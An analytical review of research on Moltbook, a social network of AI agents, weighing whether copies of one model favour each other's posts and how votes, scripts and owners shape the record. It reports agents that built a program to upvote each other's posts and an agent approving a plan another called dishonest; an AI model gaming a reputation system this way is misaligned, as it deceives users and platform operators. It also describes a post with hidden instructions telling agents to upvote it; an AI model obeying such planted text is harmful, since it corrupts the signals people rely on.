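They describe no comparison with shuffled votes, but simple arithmetic can provide part of one. If votes have no effect and an agent's highest-voted post is equally likely to be any of its *n* posts, an average of (*n* − 1)/2 posts come after it, which is a share of (*n* − 1)/(2*n*). That share is 49.5 per cent for an agent with 100 posts, 45 per cent for one with ten and 33 per cent for one with three. Much of the decline from high-karma to low-karma agents could therefore be due to low-karma agents posting less.

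This arithmetic cannot explain a figure as high as 60 per cent. Votes may encourage posting, but the number of posts on Moltbook also grew quickly. If later posts faced more competition for attention, an agent's highest-voted post would tend to be an early one.

Feng and colleagues also compared the posts of 9,214 agents with the persona descriptions on their profiles. After an agent's highest-voted post, the average similarity between its posts and its persona fell from 0.345 to 0.256. Again, they reported no shuffled comparison. Automated messages for minting a token called mbc-20 made up 57 per cent of all posts in the data, and these messages resemble hardly any persona. An agent that happened to start minting after its highest-voted post would therefore appear to have drifted from its persona because of the votes.

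| Study | Sample | What it measures | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Posts to 8 February, by 38,830 authors | Movement towards the agent's own popular posts | Shuffled votes | None detected |
| Li and colleagues | Same data | Movement towards posts the agent commented on | Random posts from the same day | None detected |
| Feng and colleagues | Posts to 28 February, by about 45,000 agents with karma | Share of posts after the highest-voted one | No baseline | About 60% at high karma, 35% at low |
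| Feng and colleagues | 9,214 of these agents | Similarity to persona before and after the highest-voted post | No baseline | Falls from 0.345 to 0.256 |

The two studies can both be right, since votes could lead an agent to post more without changing what it posts about. Li and colleagues have the better evidence on content because they used baselines. Neither study distinguishes between feedback from copies of the agent's own model and feedback from other models, so an agent might still respond differently to the two.

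### Local norms and the voices of individual agents

Feng and colleagues looked for local norms in 189 communities with at least 100 posts each. They grouped similar posts within each community and had a language model judge whether the most typical posts in each group followed a recognisable convention. In 130 communities, at least one group did. But copies with the same instructions could produce such a convention without learning from one another, and a token-minting script produces one automatically.

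Feng and colleagues also found that agents objected when minting messages flooded communities devoted to other subjects. Of 886 posts that discussed the flood, 305 complained about it, including some in communities it had not reached. This looks more like a norm that agents enforce, but it could also be many copies with the same dislike of spam reacting to the same spam.

If a shared model were the main influence on how agents write, different communities should sound alike. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 73,899 posts and comments from five Moltbook communities and a larger set from matching Reddit communities. A classifier trained to tell which community a text came from was right 60.3 per cent of the time on Moltbook and 74.1 per cent on Reddit.

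But about a third of the Moltbook agents had posted in more than one of the five communities, compared with 0.5 per cent of the Reddit users. When Goyal and colleagues kept only agents that posted in a single community, the classifier's accuracy on Moltbook rose to 80.2 per cent, higher than on Reddit. Most of the apparent sameness came from the same accounts posting in several communities.

Individual agents were also easier to tell apart than people. Given texts by 50 authors, a classifier named the right author 89.6 per cent of the time on Moltbook and 45.8 per cent on Reddit. Some of this difference is due to accounts with extreme styles and very large numbers of posts. Still, it suggests that personas and instructions strongly affect an agent's writing, on top of its model's style. A copy may therefore read a post by another copy that is quite unlike its own.

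### What an upvote records

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the top 1 per cent of agents on Moltbook received 43.5 per cent of all upvotes on posts. Favouritism among copies could contribute to this concentration, as could shared taste or the kind of herding produced in laboratory experiments.

Cheating could also distort the vote counts. The agent with the most karma had about 235,000 points and only four posts. *The Lobster Tank*, a blog analysis of the forum, gives almost the same total for an account called agent_smith and connects it with a timing flaw in the site's software that someone exploited on a large scale. The blog also describes an account that posted the same greeting 1,884 times, each with a hidden instruction telling other agents to upvote it. Agents that obeyed would have upvoted the post without judging it. Copies of one model share the same weakness, so they might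 obey at similar rates, and their votes could then look like favouritism towards the author.

Comments are no better as a record of endorsement. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6 per cent of threads consist only of direct replies to the post, and that 91.4 per cent of authors never comment in their own threads. Half of all first comments arrive within about a minute. A program trained to detect arguments classified 64.6 per cent of replies as neither supporting, disputing nor rephrasing what they answered. Much of the writing is also formulaic. Feng and colleagues found that 30.4 per cent of posts had a title that appeared at least three times. A dozen comments under a Crustafarian post could easily include several unrelated to Crustafarianism.

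Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that agents act on explicit steps and ignore general advice. Moltbook's instruction files already recommended upvoting helpful posts, but the routine for each visit did not include upvoting until around 1 March. After the change, the share of comments with at least one upvote rose from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent.

This is weak evidence that the new step made the difference. The researchers had only four days of data after the change, and over the same period the share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5 to 60.9 per cent. The new routine also discouraged unnecessary posts, and the number of posts per day fell by almost half, so agents were voting on a different mix of posts. Voting evidently did not depend on the new step, since 62.5 per cent of posts had upvotes before it was added. There is much stronger evidence that explicit rules affect other behaviour. When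 Moltbook limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions fell from 33 to 4.

### Owners and scripts

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to detect when an account's owner had intervened by looking at the timing of its posts. An agent on a timer should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person sends instructions whenever it suits them. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their average. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, and intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours give about 1.4.

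Ning Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5 per cent fell in the autonomous range, 36.8 per cent in the human range and the rest in between. An account with a value above 2 made the earliest post about Crustafarianism, on 29 January, announcing that the Church of Molt was open and that 63 prophets' seats remained.

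This supports Scott Alexander's suspicion that a person helped the religion along, but it does not establish it, because automated posting can also be irregular. An agent on a timer can visit the forum regularly but post on only some visits. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents they examined and attributed it to scripts that post in rapid bursts. Three posts also give only two intervals to judge by.

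Ning Li found further support in a 44-hour shutdown of the forum, after which every owner had to reconnect their agent. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Attentive owners would return first, but the shutdown also left a long gap in the record of any account that posted before and after it. That gap would make the account's timing look irregular unless the calculation excluded it.

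Scripts distort the record of comments even more clearly. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the 405,707 comments in Ning Li's data, nearly all on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds, so one person probably controlled all four. Two of these accounts, EnronEnjoyer and WinWard, are also the top commenters in the study by Li and colleagues, where together they wrote about 18 per cent of all comments. A script that comments on everything cannot learn from what it comments on, so if such accounts also wrote posts, they would have made agents in general look less open to influence than they are.

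Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign of owners with many agents. Of the 106,916 X accounts in their data, only eight were linked to more than one agent. But one person can open several X accounts, and 71 per cent of the linked accounts had neither a profile picture nor a biography.

The platform also supplied wording. Agents became known for writing about "my human", and Ning Li traced the phrase to Moltbook's instruction file, which suggested sharing something the agent had helped its human with. Posts that followed the file's suggestions averaged 73 upvotes, compared with 18 for other posts. Each agent could have got the phrase directly from the file, though a visitor might have taken it for a custom that agents developed together.

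### Two agents that voted for each other

Agents can also automate their votes. One owner of three agents on Moltbook reported that the first two built a program to upvote each other's posts. The third agent came online later and, after talking with them, was enthusiastic about their other projects but asked to stay out of the voting program. The owner mentions Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. If all three ran on it, copies of the same model made different choices about exchanging votes.

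The program did not read the posts, so neither their style nor their content could have affected its votes. The two agents also had the same owner, which may have mattered more than their shared model. In a table of votes sorted by model, these votes would still appear as copies favouring copies.

The owner noticed a similar split over another plan. A newly started agent objected to it as dishonest, while a long-running one approved of it enthusiastically. The owner had talked with the agents a good deal and thought this had probably influenced them.

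It is unclear how common automatic upvoting is among agents. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that an agent called Eudaemon campaigned against it. The campaign puzzled him because the posts he saw had only one or two upvotes each, and he wondered whether the agent had imagined the problem.

In an online discussion of these events, one participant argued that agents do not particularly identify with the model they run on. The participant's main example was Pith, the agent that moved from Claude to Kimi and described the change as waking up in a different body. The participant also thought an agent's values depend largely on its context, citing the agent that commented on other agents' posts from an Islamic perspective.

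The owner of the three agents disagreed about values, arguing that training fixes them, while context changes what a model infers its user wants. In the owner's view, a model will readily discuss Islamic tradition because there is no reason not to. But Claude refused when the owner used a long conversation to lead it towards helping with a genocide.

If agents do not identify with their model, they have little reason to favour a post because Claude wrote it. They could still like its prose because the wording is familiar, which requires no sense of identity. And if the owner is right that training fixes values, copies might support the same doctrines whoever wrote them. Both sides argued from a handful of cases, and anecdotes about how agents describe themselves are poor evidence of how they vote.

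### Chirper, where the model is known

Chirper is an older social network for AI agents. Lin and colleagues analysed its English posts from April to June 2023, when its agents ran on ChatGPT, so the model behind the posts is known.

Agents on Chirper tended to follow accounts whose posts resembled their own. All the accounts ran on ChatGPT, so a preference for their own model cannot explain why they followed some and not others, but a shared language, subject or persona could. On a platform with several models, the same habit might look like favouritism between copies. For example, if Claude agents mostly discussed philosophy and GPT agents mostly discussed trading, each group would follow its own members even if no agent preferred its own model.

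Chirper also gives only partial support to the finding that word meanings are unstable on Moltbook, though Lin and colleagues present it as supporting evidence. The average change in a word's use on Chirper was 0.135, much closer to Reddit's 0.120 than to Moltbook's 0.226. A word's closest neighbours did change more on Chirper than on Moltbook, with an overlap of 0.181. Both Chirper figures come from only six weeks of posts.

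### Why the direct test is missing

None of these studies compares how copies and unrelated models vote on the same posts, and the public data contain too little information about models and voters for anyone to make that comparison.

Only about one in eight of the 10,465 agents in Lin and colleagues' sample of introductions named a model. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5 per cent of profiles name one. Claude accounts for 89 per cent of the models named in profiles, but agents that name their model may not be typical of the rest, and a keyword search can also pick up a model that an agent mentions but doesn't run on.

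Even if two agents correctly report the same model family, they may not be copies of the same model. Lin and colleagues examined the writing of 82 Claude agents more closely, and 38 of them had not said whether they ran on Opus, Sonnet or another type of Claude.

Votes are harder to study. Feng and colleagues combined ten public datasets of Moltbook activity and listed what each contributes, such as owners' profiles, nested comments or labels for harmful content, but the list does not include voters' identities. This fits Price and colleagues' observation that the site's interface shows vote totals without names. Goyal and colleagues, who used the dataset with the most agents, note that it also lacks information about models, prompts and autonomy.

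Comments carry names, so a researcher could compare who comments on whose posts, but there would be very little data. The roughly 1,290 agents that named a model are about 0.75 per cent of those registered. If they were as active as the average agent, they would have written about 0.75 per cent of the comments, and about 0.75 per cent of those would be on one another's posts. That is fewer than 400 of the 6.7 million comments that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected. Four in five of these agents named Claude, so only about 17 comments would be between agents that both named other models. Very active agents could raise the numbers, but then the result would depend on a few accounts.

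A usable record would also need to include the agents that saw a post and did not upvote it. If copies of one model make up most of the audience, they will cast most of the votes even if they don't favour their own writing. Moltbook's operators could log which posts each agent fetched, and owners could declare which model each agent runs on.

Even with such a log, researchers could not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the owner. Owners choose their agents' models, and people who choose Claude may also give their agents different jobs and interests from people who choose Kimi. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to assign models to accounts at random and keep each account's persona and memory the same.
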